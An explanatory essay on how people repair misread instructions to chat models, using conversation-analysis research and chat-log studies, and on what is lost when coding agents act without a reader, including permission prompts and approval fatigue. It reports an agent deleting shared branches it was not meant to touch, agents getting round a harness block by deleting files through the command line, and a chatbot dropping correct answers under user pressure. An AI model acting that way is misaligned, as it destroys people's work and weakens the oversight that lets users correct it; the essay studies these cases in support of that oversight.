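# How human readers repaired ambiguous instructions to AI systems, and what happened when agents began to act on them directly

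## What does a reader do when a chat model misreads a request?

People give instructions to AI systems in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unsaid. A chat model is a language model that answers typed messages with text, and the reader decides what to do with that text. If the model misreads the request, the reader can say so and ask again. Conversation researchers use the term "repair" for correcting a misunderstanding in conversation, as in "no, I meant the other file". People do this all day and hardly notice. The habit has become a safety question because companies now also run the same models as agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them edit files, run commands or call services. An agent can act on a misreading before anyone has seen it.

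Suppose a programmer asks a chat model, "How do I clean up the old branches in our repository?" A repository is the shared store of a project's code, and a branch is a line of work inside it where someone can make changes without disturbing the main version. Once the team merges those changes into the main version, the branch has no further use, but people forget to delete branches and they pile up. The model answers with a short script that deletes every branch on the shared server with no new work in the last ninety days, which is a sensible reading of "old."

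The programmer reads the script and notices the ninety-day cutoff. A colleague, Priya, has been on leave since the spring, and her half-finished rewrite of the billing code is on a branch that nobody has touched for four months. The branch hasn't been merged, so deleting it could destroy the only shared copy. The programmer writes back, "No, I don't mean by age. I mean the ones we've already merged. Priya's billing branch is old, but she's coming back to it." The model's second script selects only the branches whose changes are already in the main version. The programmer reads that one too and runs it, having lost about a minute to the misreading.

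The instruction here is the sentence the programmer typed, and the intent is the result the programmer wanted, which was to get rid of the leftover branches and touch nothing else. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open what to do, which object to do it to, or how far to go. This one left open all of that: "clean up" could mean delete or archive, "old" could mean untouched or finished with, and the branches could be the ones on the programmer's laptop or the ones everybody shares. Nearly every request has such gaps, but they do harm only when the model fills one differently than the user would have.

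The programmer could also have closed the window in annoyance. That would have been a veto, which means rejecting an output or action without correcting the understanding behind it. A veto would have saved Priya's branch just as well, but the clutter would have remained, and asking the same question the next day would probably have produced the same script.

### How people repair talk with each other

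Conversation analysts work from transcripts of recorded everyday talk, and their basic description of repair comes from a 1977 paper by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. The word "correction" can cover both pointing out trouble and fixing it, but the paper treats them separately. Either step can be taken by the person whose words caused the trouble or by someone else, and all four combinations appear in the recordings. One speaker says "this year" and immediately changes it to "this quarter". Another searches for a first name, and a listener supplies it. A man confirms that Al is here today, hears "He is?" after a two-second silence, and changes his answer to "Well he was." In the fourth combination, a listener replaces the speaker's word with a better one.

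Some of the four kinds of repair are much more common than others. Speakers mostly fix their own words, usually before they have finished the sentence. Listeners who spot trouble tend only to point to it ("Who?", "All the what?") and let the speaker fix it, even when they plainly know the right word. They often wait a moment first, which gives the speaker one more chance to fix it unprompted. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, using "preference" to mean a regularity in how turns at talk are organized, not what anyone wants.

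Chat with a model keeps this arrangement in a reduced form. Users correct themselves in the text box, before they send the message. The model then takes the turn in which a human colleague would have asked "old how?" It can use that turn to ask a clarifying question, to settle what the user meant before it goes on. In the branch example, the model went straight to writing a script, so any repair depended on the programmer's next message.

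When a reader corrects a chat model's misreading, the correction resembles what Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls third position repair. One person speaks, the other answers without noticing any difficulty, and the answer shows the first speaker that the other has misunderstood. The first speaker then redoes the original turn. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a fire dispatcher asks a caller for the house number. The caller replies that he has no phone, and says so again when the dispatcher queries it. The dispatcher says, "No I mean the uh house number," and gets it.

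These repairs follow a very regular pattern. The speaker opens with "no", may then reject the wrong reading ("I don't mean X"), and then makes the repair proper, usually beginning with "I mean". (If the other person has heard a complaint and apologised, the speaker accepts the apology before denying that there was any complaint.) Schegloff lists four main ways to make the repair proper. The speaker can contrast the intended meaning with the mistaken one, rephrase it, give specifics, or explain. The programmer's message about the branches follows the pattern almost clause by clause, with a "no", a rejection of age as the test, a contrast with merging, and an explanation about Priya.

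To make such a repair, Schegloff points out, the first speaker has to understand the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misunderstanding, and which one. This is seldom hard in a phone call. But when the reply is a script, a user who cannot read the line that selects branches by date has no way to notice the misreading, even though it is on the screen.

People also let misreadings go uncorrected. Schegloff describes a phone call in which a woman asks her sister whether the sister's husband has given up his golf that day. The sister thinks the question is about her and complains that she can't go out in the boat. The first woman commiserates, then asks about the husband again as though for the first time. Nothing in the exchange has the form of a repair, and someone who passes over a misunderstanding this way may even appear to have agreed with it. Counting corrections in chat logs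 presents the same problem, because a user who lets a slightly wrong answer pass and types a new question looks much like a satisfied one.

If neither party notices the misunderstanding in these few turns, conversation has no further regular place for catching it. It comes to light only if later talk happens to depend on it, which may never happen. Schegloff therefore calls repair after the next turn the last defence of shared understanding built into the structure of conversation.

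*Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), describes repair as part of grounding, the process by which both parties come to believe that the listener has understood to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan argue that saying a question aloud is not enough to ask it. In one of their transcripts, a man says to a woman, "do you and your husband have a car", and she answers "have a car?" The two treat the question as asked only after he has said "yeah" and she has answered "no". A fitting answer is among the best evidence of understanding because it shows how the listener took the question and requires no extra turn, while one that doesn't fit reveals a problem and sets off a repair.

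People check understanding more strictly when the stakes are higher. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator in over 70 percent of cases, because a nearly correct number is useless. Deletion calls for the same strictness. A script that selects branches "older than ninety days" leaves the reader to work out which branches those are. A list of the forty branches, including Priya's, is much closer to reading the number back.

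Clark and Brennan argue that people send incomplete requests because they try to keep down the total work both sides do to understand each other, and a rough first try plus a quick fix often takes less work than a perfect sentence. Davies (2006) disputes the "both sides" part. She coded how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a body of dialogue, tested the rival principles, and found the strongest support for the view that each speaker saves his or her own effort. On either account, the programmer types eleven words and presses return. The accounts differ on what happens when the script arrives. A programmer who cares about joint effort has a reason to read it closely, while one who is only saving his own effort will be tempted to skim.

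### What the reader adds

In the branch example, the programmer did several different things in one short message, and a system without the programmer would have to replace each in a different way.

The programmer's first step was to notice the misreading. Nothing in the script marked it as doubtful, and the model didn't indicate that "old" could have meant anything else. The programmer noticed because the script conflicted with their understanding of the repository. Otherwise, the rest of the exchange would not have happened, however much the programmer knew and however readily the model would have changed its answer.

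Then the programmer supplied context the model never had. The programmer knew that Priya is on leave and means to come back to her branch, but this was not in the conversation, and even a better reader of English could not have inferred it from the words "old branches". The model also lacked the merge status of each branch, which anyone with access to the repository can look up but the chat model could not.

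The programmer also reworded the request. Reformulation means putting the same request in other words because the first wording failed, and pure reformulation adds no facts. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a radio host asks a caller who has become frightened of driving over bridges what she is afraid of. When that gets nowhere, he tries "What kind of fear" instead. Users of chat models do this constantly. "Tidy up the stale branches" would also have been a reformulation, but a useless one, because the request was missing a fact and "stale" is ambiguous in the same way as "old". Replacing "old" with "already merged" worked because it added the missing distinction.

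A fourth case looks the same on the screen, but the model hasn't misread anything. Suppose Priya's branch didn't exist. The programmer reads a script that deletes every merged branch, notices that it would delete the branches kept for last year's releases, and only then realises that those should stay. Until then, the programmer had no intent about release branches for the model to misread.

The closest parallel in the conversation literature is an exchange in Schegloff's paper. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?" he says, and she realises that he wants one to keep. Schegloff treats the second question as a follow-up request, in which the man responds to what she did by being more specific. The transcript can't show whether he had a wall calendar in mind from the start or thought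 of it on seeing the desk one, and chat transcripts have the same limitation. The difference matters for the design of AI systems. A model that asked "which branches do you mean?" at the outset might draw out a distinction the user already had in mind. The question will help less if the user hasn't yet thought of the distinction, and giving them an answer to react to may work better.

### Does the model understand the correction?

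All of this gives the user most of the credit, and some researchers would give nearly all of it. The sociologists Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue in *Performance without understanding* that a chatbot gets through trouble in a conversation by using its partner's feedback, and that it needs no understanding to do so. They start from Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which communication does not require two minds to share a thought. Each side produces something that the other can make its own sense of. A machine can do that if its output is informative and fits the occasion. In their view, the intelligence seen in the exchange belongs to the people who wrote the training text and to the person typing.

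They illustrate the argument with three dialogues with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In the first, they tell it that Mandy is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, then ask how tall "Mandi" is. ChatGPT treats the spelling as a mistake and ranks her tallest. Asked the same about Zara and then "Sara", it answers that it has no information about Sara. Either response is defensible, but a person unsure whether the two spellings meant the same person might have asked, and ChatGPT never did.

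The second dialogue begins, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot assumed that the violin broke and offered sympathy. Pütz and Esposito then edited the user's next message several times to compare the replies. When they complained of small pieces of glass without saying that the chatbot had misunderstood, it switched to the bottle without acknowledging the change. When they wrote that they had not meant the violin and that the bottle broke, it apologised and got the story right. When they wrote that "the other thing broke" and again mentioned the glass, it apologised but wrongly said that a bottle had been dropped. Pütz and Esposito conclude from these differences that the successes were accidental. The chatbot was reusing the wording of each correction, and did well when that wording happened to contain enough information.

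In the third example, they ask a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number, which it is. The chatbot says no, reasoning that 97 times 101 is 9797, which is a different number. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologizes and gives the right answer, but after "Are you now sure?" it apologizes again and goes back to the wrong one. They think the model follows whatever the user's last message seems to suggest.

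Using feedback does not show that a chatbot lacks understanding. People also use feedback to correct misunderstandings, and theories of repair and grounding mostly describe how they do it. The man who told the fire dispatcher that he had no phone needed someone to tell him what the question was before he answered it correctly, but nobody would conclude that he did not understand English. Pütz and Esposito need a further premise to reach their conclusion, and the best candidate is the claim that the chatbot never reconsiders the first message in light of the correction. Their evidence for it is the "other thing" version of the dialogue, in which the chatbot picked the right object and lost only the account of how it broke. That could equally be a sign of partial understanding. The dialogue also can't show how the chatbot picked the object, because the user's message mentions either the bottle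 or glass in every version they print. A message that said only "No, the other thing" would have been a better test.

The evidence is also limited to three dialogues, staged to cause trouble, with a model that several newer generations have since replaced. They can illustrate a theory but not establish it. Pütz and Esposito report in a note that the chatbot later returned to the correct answer about 9791 and stuck to it, and that on some topics they could not talk it into wrong answers. They call it an open question how such systems represent what they know.

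Whichever side is right about understanding, it was the user who noticed the misreading in all three dialogues. The chatbot filled each gap with a likely reading and carried on, and any correction began with the user. But a user who doesn't know the correct answer can damage an exchange as easily as repair it. In the prime number dialogue, the question "Are you now sure?" contained no information, yet it led the chatbot to abandon a correct answer.

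### What repair needs

A reader can do this work only under certain conditions, and the branch example met them all without anyone having arranged it.

The reader has to see the model's interpretation before it takes effect. A chat answer allows this as a by-product, because any script the model proposes has to use some meaning of "old", and nothing happens to the repository until a person runs the script. This doesn't protect a programmer who pastes the script straight into a terminal, or one whose script defines "old" in a line too dense to follow.

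The reader also has to know the context that the model lacks. A new employee in the programmer's place who had never heard of Priya would read every line of the ninety-day script, find nothing wrong, and approve it.

Correction also has to be easy. Clark and Brennan distinguish the consequences of a fault from the effort of repairing it, and note that faults tend to snowball, so speakers want to repair them quickly. In chat, a repair takes one sentence and a few seconds of waiting. After a deletion, a sentence can't undo the mistake, and somebody has to find out whether Priya's laptop still has a copy. Time isn't the only obstacle to repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing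 an artificial agent.

People talking to each other mostly meet these conditions without special effort. Abbaschian quotes an estimate, from research across many languages, that someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes of conversation. He argues that misunderstanding has always been survivable because people can correct it continuously and with little effort. He thinks AI systems placed between people have lowered the share of misreadings that anyone catches, without making misreadings more frequent. His paper synthesizes other people's research and doesn't measure that share. He also writes that an AI system in such a chain cannot notice its own misreading, but nothing in his opening argument supports a claim that strong. His point about fewer misreadings being caught requires only that the person who used to catch the error no longer sees it in time.

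Suppose a company reviews a million chat model conversations about code repositories and finds no lost branches. This is partly because the models often read requests correctly. It may also be because programmers noticed the ninety days and typed a sentence to correct the model, and we can't separate the two causes by counting lost branches. If readers caught a large share of the misreadings, this safety record is much weaker evidence of what the models will do with "clean up the old branches" when they can run the script themselves.

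## How often did chat users correct misread requests, and did it work?

When a user corrects a chat model in writing, the correction stays in the log, where researchers can count it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted corrections in two collections of real conversations. The first, WildChat, came from people who used several OpenAI models for free and agreed to share their logs. The second came from Bing Chat, a commercial service with millions of users that also ran on OpenAI models. For a human baseline, the paper used MultiWOZ, a crowdsourced collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant.

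GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the messages using a prompt that defined each kind of move. Telling the assistant to write the code in JavaScript instead of Python, for example, counts as a repair. Clarification is a looser category that covers questions about what the other side meant and early attempts to clear up a misunderstanding.

| Share of turns in which… | Assistant is a chat model | Assistant is a person |
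|---|---|---|
| the user repairs | 18% | 3% |
| the user reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| the user clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| the assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| the assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Counting both repairs and reformulations, people corrected chat models in nearly one message out of four, and human assistants in about one out of fourteen. Some users started a new session instead. WildChat has user identifiers, so Shaikh and colleagues could follow users across sessions. Among users with several sessions, they found that 10.7% of sessions opened by repairing or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes.

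The paper links these frequent corrections to how rarely the models asked clarifying questions. If a model asks "which language?", the user doesn't have to correct a wrong guess. But the human assistants asked such questions just as rarely, and their users still had little to correct. Perhaps the assistants understood the requests better, or the requests were easier. Shaikh and colleagues note that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

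The assistants differed much more in how much they said. Nearly half of the models' turns went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for. Shaikh and colleagues treat this as a way of handling uncertainty, since a long answer that covers several things the user might want is more likely to include the right one. This works fairly well in chat because the reader can take the useful part and ignore the rest.

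### How solid are the rates?

To test the labelling, three of the paper's authors labelled 30 conversations containing 108 messages by hand. At first they often disagreed about what counted as a clarification and what counted as a follow-up question. After a round of discussion and relabelling, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Measured against their final labels, GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score for repair was 0.74, but the sample contained only ten repairs, so two or three different labels would have changed it noticeably.

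The split between repair and reformulation looks doubtful. The paper reports repair at 18% and reformulation at 5%, but also says that restarts, at 10.7%, were more common than repairs, which would be true if the 18% and 5% were swapped. In the hand-labelled sample, repairs and reformulations were about equally common, at ten and eleven. It seems safer to use the combined figure of 23%, or somewhat less if some messages received both labels.

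Even the sum is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. The first turn of a conversation was corrective with probability 0.12 on WildChat and 0.08 on Bing Chat. When it was, the next turn was also corrective with probability 0.30 on WildChat and 0.32 on Bing Chat. An opening message has no earlier answer to correct, so "first turn" presumably means the user's first reaction to the model, unless the figure includes people who opened a new chat to redo an old request.

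Suppose it means the first reaction and the two WildChat probabilities hold throughout a conversation, so that a correction follows an ordinary message 12% of the time and another correction 30% of the time. The long-run share of corrections, x, then satisfies x = 0.30x + 0.12(1 − x), which gives about 15%. The same calculation for Bing Chat gives about 11%. To reach 23%, corrections would have to become much more frequent as conversations went on. That could well happen, since some conversations are long because something went wrong. The appendix lists exactly two messages per dialogue for all three collections, which doesn't help settle the question, because a dialogue of one request and one answer has no room for a correction.

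A cautious estimate is that between a tenth and a quarter of user messages corrected the model. Users corrected human assistants in 7% of turns, so the difference is rather small if the true figure for the model is near a tenth.

The logs are also old. WildChat appeared in 2024, and several generations of models have come out since. Newer models may need less correcting because they interpret requests better, but people also give them longer and vaguer jobs, which would raise the rate. The 18% is therefore not a reliable estimate for the models of 2026.

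### Misreadings, factual errors and second thoughts

A count of corrections mixes different kinds of events. Sometimes the model misreads the request, as when the programmer in the branch example asks for merged branches and gets old ones. Sometimes it interprets the request correctly but gets a fact wrong, and the user corrects the fact. And sometimes it does what the user asked, and only then does the user realize they wanted something else, as with last year's release branches. A clarifying question could have prevented the misreading but not the factual error.

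The ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university show how hard these are to separate. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 10,536 messages that the students exchanged with it between December 2022 and January 2024. Two researchers developed 42 categories from a sample of 1,882 messages, and GPT-4o then assigned one category to every message.

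One category covers messages in which a student rephrases, corrects or narrows an earlier request after ChatGPT misread it. These messages typically begin with "I mean" or "no I meant". One student writes "no i mean without using boolean", and another names the right author of a story. A third, who wanted to use a function in the programming language R to find the grades for a set of scores, objects to code that makes the student assign them. These corrections have the same form as the third position repairs in Schegloff's phone calls, including the "no" at the start.

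Other messages in the category are harder to classify. One student asks ChatGPT to keep the whole essay and just take out about 300 words. ChatGPT may have dropped whole sections when the student had wanted light trimming, or the student may have asked for something shorter, seen the result, and decided that the sections were worth keeping. The message would read the same in both cases. The scheme used by Shaikh and colleagues has the same problem. It classifies "Can you make it longer?" as a follow-up, which signals that all is well, and telling the model to give just the story and nothing else as a repair. Either could express what the user wanted from the beginning or a reaction to the output.

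The repair category also includes disputes about facts. One of the codebook's examples of repair is a message beginning "thats wrong its A", in which a student disputed the answer to a multiple-choice question about a null hypothesis, the statistical assumption that two groups do not differ. ChatGPT had understood the question, and the correct answer was B. Elsewhere the codebook lists the same message as an example of frustration. Ammari and colleagues report good agreement between GPT-4o and human coders, with kappas from 0.75 to 0.91, but these scores are for five broad groups of categories. Repair is in one of those groups, and a high score for the group doesn't establish that the model could distinguish repair from frustration.

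*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same logs, uses the term "repair literacy" for the skill of diagnosing AI failures, negotiating over them and recovering from them. According to the paper, students learn this skill through use, and hardly anyone teaches it. For example, a calculus student asks ChatGPT to solve for V(s), then adds the starting value v(0) = 0, without which the problem has no unique answer. The student had identified the missing information, which takes more skill than noticing a bad answer.

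The term is useful, but the logs offer mixed evidence of how common the skill was among students. Ammari and colleagues found sustained testing of answers in only 7 of the 36 histories, and say that students more often accepted fluent answers without checking them. An average rate of repair would then hide a large difference between the few users who correct a lot and others who would have let the ninety-day script run.

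### Did the corrections work?

On WildChat, 30% of corrective first turns were immediately followed by another corrective turn. Shaikh and colleagues say that early failures cascade into later ones. The figures fit that description, but they would look the same if some requests were simply hard. A user who asks for something the model cannot do may correct it repeatedly, even if the first failure didn't cause the second. Either way, one correction often wasn't enough. The other 70% includes users who settled for less or changed the subject as well as users who got what they wanted, so it isn't a success rate.

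In some exchanges in the student logs, one message was enough to correct ChatGPT. It gave the mean of a list of scores as 11, the student asked whether it wasn't 12.167, and ChatGPT apologised and agreed. Another student pasted in an interview question about why "you" were qualified for a job in a residence hall. ChatGPT took "you" literally and replied that as an AI it had no qualifications. The student reworded the request to ask how one might answer, and ChatGPT gave an outline and then a sample answer.

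Other repairs failed. In a 91-turn conversation about a program in assembly, the low-level language of processor instructions, one student repeatedly told ChatGPT that its answers didn't work. ChatGPT kept apologising but never produced a working answer.

ChatGPT could also misread the correction itself. In a session of 141 turns, a student submitted lines of R code and asked whether each was right. ChatGPT rejected a variable name that began with a dot, which R allows. "its fine its right," the student wrote, meaning the code. ChatGPT took this as praise for its own answer and said it was glad to have helped. The student didn't pursue it. A search for apologies or new attempts would have missed this exchange.

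Earlier in the same session, the student had insisted on the wrong answer to the null-hypothesis question. ChatGPT resisted at first, then reversed itself three times and ended with the student's answer. About a hundred turns later, the student tried the same tactic on a misspelled file extension, but ChatGPT kept to the correct answer. A model that gives in to pressure will seem easy to correct whenever the user is right. Agreement after a correction in a chat log is therefore poor evidence that the model now has the right answer.

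Ammari and colleagues caution that they drew these excerpts from students who used ChatGPT for a long time or increasingly often, so the balance of successes and failures doesn't show how often repair works. In a regression of each week's use on the previous week's messages, apologies by ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of more use, while repair messages from students predicted less use. Ammari and colleagues conclude that students find it rewarding when the system acknowledges a breakdown and fixes it. But the assembly conversation was full of apologies with no fix, and they acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate those from apologies that came with one. The regression also used dozens of categories with only 36 students, so it is weak evidence of what repair achieved.

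### Could the models have asked first?

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether they could predict trouble from the request alone. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on WildChat conversations to forecast what kind of move the user would make next. Given one request that led to a particular move and one that did not, the model ranked the first as more likely to lead to it about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The wording of a request therefore helped this model predict trouble only a little. We would expect this if trouble often depends on facts that only the user has, like Priya's plans for her billing branch.

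They then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 tasks, from requests where the forecaster had been both right and most confident. The model should just answer in about a quarter of the tasks, and ask a clarifying question or offer a follow-up in the rest. One request that needs a clarifying question reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon or from someone editing a drawing.

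Shaikh and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 23%. Picking responses at random would score 33%. A model that never asked anything would score about 24% on the test set, because 139 of its 578 tasks call for no question. The tested models behaved in nearly that way, answering directly in 96% of the cases where that was right and taking the initiative in about 2% of the cases where they should have. When the researchers used the forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to ask, the small Llama model reached 54% without any training to ask.

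The answer key is somewhat suspect because it comes from what one user did next in a conversation with an older model. A bare request to predict a football match counts as needing clarification, though a reasonable assistant might just give a prediction and say how uncertain it is. I wouldn't read much into small differences between scores, but a few debatable tasks can't explain a rate as low as 2%.

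### What the logs leave out

If the programmer in the branch example had noticed the ninety-day cutoff and used a text editor to replace that line with a test for merged branches, the log would contain the request and the answer, but no sign that the programmer had corrected a misreading. Programmers and writers who know what they want have good reason to work this way, since changing one line is quicker than explaining the change.

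A user who sends no correction may also have given up. One student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book, was told that it could not see images, typed an insult and left. Another student left without complaining. This student was looking for a recent novel for young adults, and ChatGPT invented one, with a title, a plot and a publication date. The student asked where to find it, was told to try bookshops or libraries, asked one unrelated question and stopped. Ammari and colleagues interpret this kind of exit as a tacit judgment that the model had let the student down. That's plausible, but the student may equally have gone to look for the book.

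Users leave no sign of the misreadings they never notice, which limits what we can infer about safety from any correction rate. If we assume for simplicity that the 18% is accurate and all of it concerns misreadings, models could have misread 20% of requests and users corrected nine out of ten of those, or models could have misread 60% and users corrected three out of ten. Users were an effective safeguard in the first case. In the second, most misreadings got past them even in chat, and the damage was small mainly because a wrong answer on a screen is fairly harmless.

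## What is lost when an agent acts before anyone reads its interpretation?

Suppose the programmer gives the branch request to an agent with write access to the shared repository. The programmer types, "Clean up the old branches in our repository," and turns to something else. The agent lists the branches on the shared server with the date each was last changed. It takes "old" to mean untouched for ninety days and deletes the forty branches that qualify, including Priya's billing branch. A minute later it reports that it has removed forty stale branches.

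The chat model misread the request in the same way, but its ninety-day cutoff was in a script that did nothing until the programmer ran it. The agent writes and runs the command in one step, so the programmer first learns of the cutoff from the report, if it appears there at all. The programmer can still type "No, I mean the ones we've already merged," and the agent will probably get its next attempt right, but Priya's branch will stay deleted until someone finds another copy.

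In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic describes a very similar case adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

Besides the cutoff, the request leaves the agent to decide whether to work on the programmer's laptop or the shared server, whether to delete or archive, which date counts as the last change, and what to do about release branches and other people's work. A script shows most of these choices on one page, while an agent spreads them over a series of commands. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model go through about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and judge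 who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Choosing a ninety-day cutoff looks like an execution decision, even though it determines whose work is kept.

The user who could correct an agent's misreading may not be watching it work. A chat user has to read the answer to use it, but people give work to agents largely so that they can stop watching. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people supervising agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. One of the agents let users take over at any moment, but six of the eight said they still didn't know when to check. One said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

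The agent does have one advantage over the chat model, because it can look things up. A quick query would have shown that Priya's branch contained unmerged work. Git, the software that manages most code repositories, refuses by default to delete an unmerged branch on the user's own machine, but it doesn't check for unmerged work when someone deletes a branch on a shared server.

### A rough estimate of the loss

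A small model helps to show how much the reader is worth. Its numbers are only illustrative. Let m be the chance that the system misreads a request, d the chance that a reader notices in time, r the cost of repairing the misreading, and L the loss if the system acts on it. The expected loss per request is then:

- with a reader: m[dr + (1 − d)L]
- without a reader: mL

Suppose the system misreads one request in ten, the reader notices four misreadings out of five, a repair takes one minute, and acting on a misreading wastes 300 minutes. The expected loss per request is about 6 minutes with a reader and 30 minutes without. Almost all of the 6 minutes comes from misreadings the reader misses, since repairs add only about five seconds per request.

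The difference between the two cases is md(L − r), or about 24 minutes. The model leaves out reading time, so this is also the most time a reader could sensibly spend on each request. If L falls to 10 minutes, the difference drops to 43 seconds, and a programmer who needs a minute to check a script would do better to run it unread. People who stop reading what an agent proposes may therefore be behaving sensibly on most requests, and the habit hurts them only on the few where L is large.

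The model treats a request as a single choice. If a request involves 20 unstated choices and each has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 choices, it is 63%. These figures assume independent errors, but errors are often related. An agent that misunderstands "old" will apply the same mistake to all forty branches. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without errors, but a run that goes wrong does more damage.

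Zhou and colleagues built a fuller version of this kind of model to decide when an agent should stop and ask for confirmation. It counts the time a user spends confirming a result, finding the first wrong step and correcting it, plus the time the agent takes to redo the work. The chances of success at each step multiply, so in one example, an agent that gets each of five steps right between 70% and 90% of the time has a 32% chance of getting all five right. The model puts checks close together over the early steps and lets the last two run without a stop.

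In one experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents with built-in errors. Participants finished 13.54% faster with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. But the study's model assumes that outputs are clearly right or wrong and that the agent can always redo a bad step. It measures every mistake in lost time, so it doesn't account for permanent losses, such as a file that nobody can recover.

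Many agent errors can be undone, which lowers L. If Priya's laptop still has her branch, for example, she can put it back on the server in a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though Claude made this judgment, often with little information about the surrounding system.

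Recovery is much harder after mistakes bad enough for people to write about. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Where they could tell whether recovery was possible, it was easy in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29%, and was impossible for at least some of the loss in 40%. Few people report a file they quickly restored, so we can infer little about the average mistake from these percentages.

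A single value of L doesn't show this spread. An average of 300 minutes could mean that nineteen out of twenty misreadings waste five minutes each and the twentieth wastes about twelve working days. The model also treats readers as equally attentive whatever the stakes, unlike the callers who repeated telephone numbers back to the operator. If readers are more careful when L is large, removing them loses more time than the average value of d implies.

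### What a permission prompt leaves out

Most agents run with some checks. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands and controls when a person is consulted. A common safeguard is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single command or edit before it runs. This seems to restore the human reader's role, since the programmer now sees the deletion before it happens.

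Whether the programmer catches the misreading depends on what the prompt displays. If the agent's command lists all forty branch names, a careful programmer may well spot Priya's. But the agent can just as easily write one line that finds every branch with no changes since a certain date and passes the results to a delete command. The prompt then contains no branch names, and the cutoff date is in the middle of dense syntax. In both cases, the programmer never reads the sentence that would have revealed the misreading, such as "I'm taking 'old' to mean untouched for ninety days, merged or not."

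*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products on the market show only a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a short command can be opaque. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

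Showing the command more clearly would solve only part of the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie entirely outside the action. With the branches, some of that information is in an earlier step, when the agent settled on ninety days, and some is the programmer's knowledge that Priya is coming back.

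The prompt also limits what the user can answer. An agent that receives a bare "deny" learns that it may not run this command, but not that it has misunderstood "old", so it might reasonably try a different command. Zhong and colleagues describe agents doing this when the harness blocked them, for example by deleting files through the command line after losing their built-in delete tool. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also want permission systems to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, the programmer may be happy for the agent to delete branches in general but still want to keep some of these forty.

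### How closely do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In plan review, the user reads the agent's intended steps and approves or corrects them before the agent acts. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review permission prompts badly, because it was arguing for fewer prompts and was about to make an automated check the default in place of user approval.

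A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve commands by reflex, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands were probably safe and routine, but says that a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. That suspicion is fair, but the approval rate doesn't measure how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

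Users may read plans with far more care than commands, but the 39% could also be this high because a plan contains many more choices. If users objected to any single choice 3% of the time, whether it appeared in a command or a plan, they would object to at least one choice in 39% of plans with sixteen choices. Some rejections will also have come from users who realized what they wanted only after seeing the plan. Still, the comparison supports the conclusion that showing users a plan leads many of them to object before the agent has changed anything.

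Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%). They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

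The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. But fatigue can't explain why the rate was only 17% near the start. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could hurt anyone. They had no project of their own to protect. They also had no colleague like Priya, so they lacked the knowledge a reader uses to catch a misreading.

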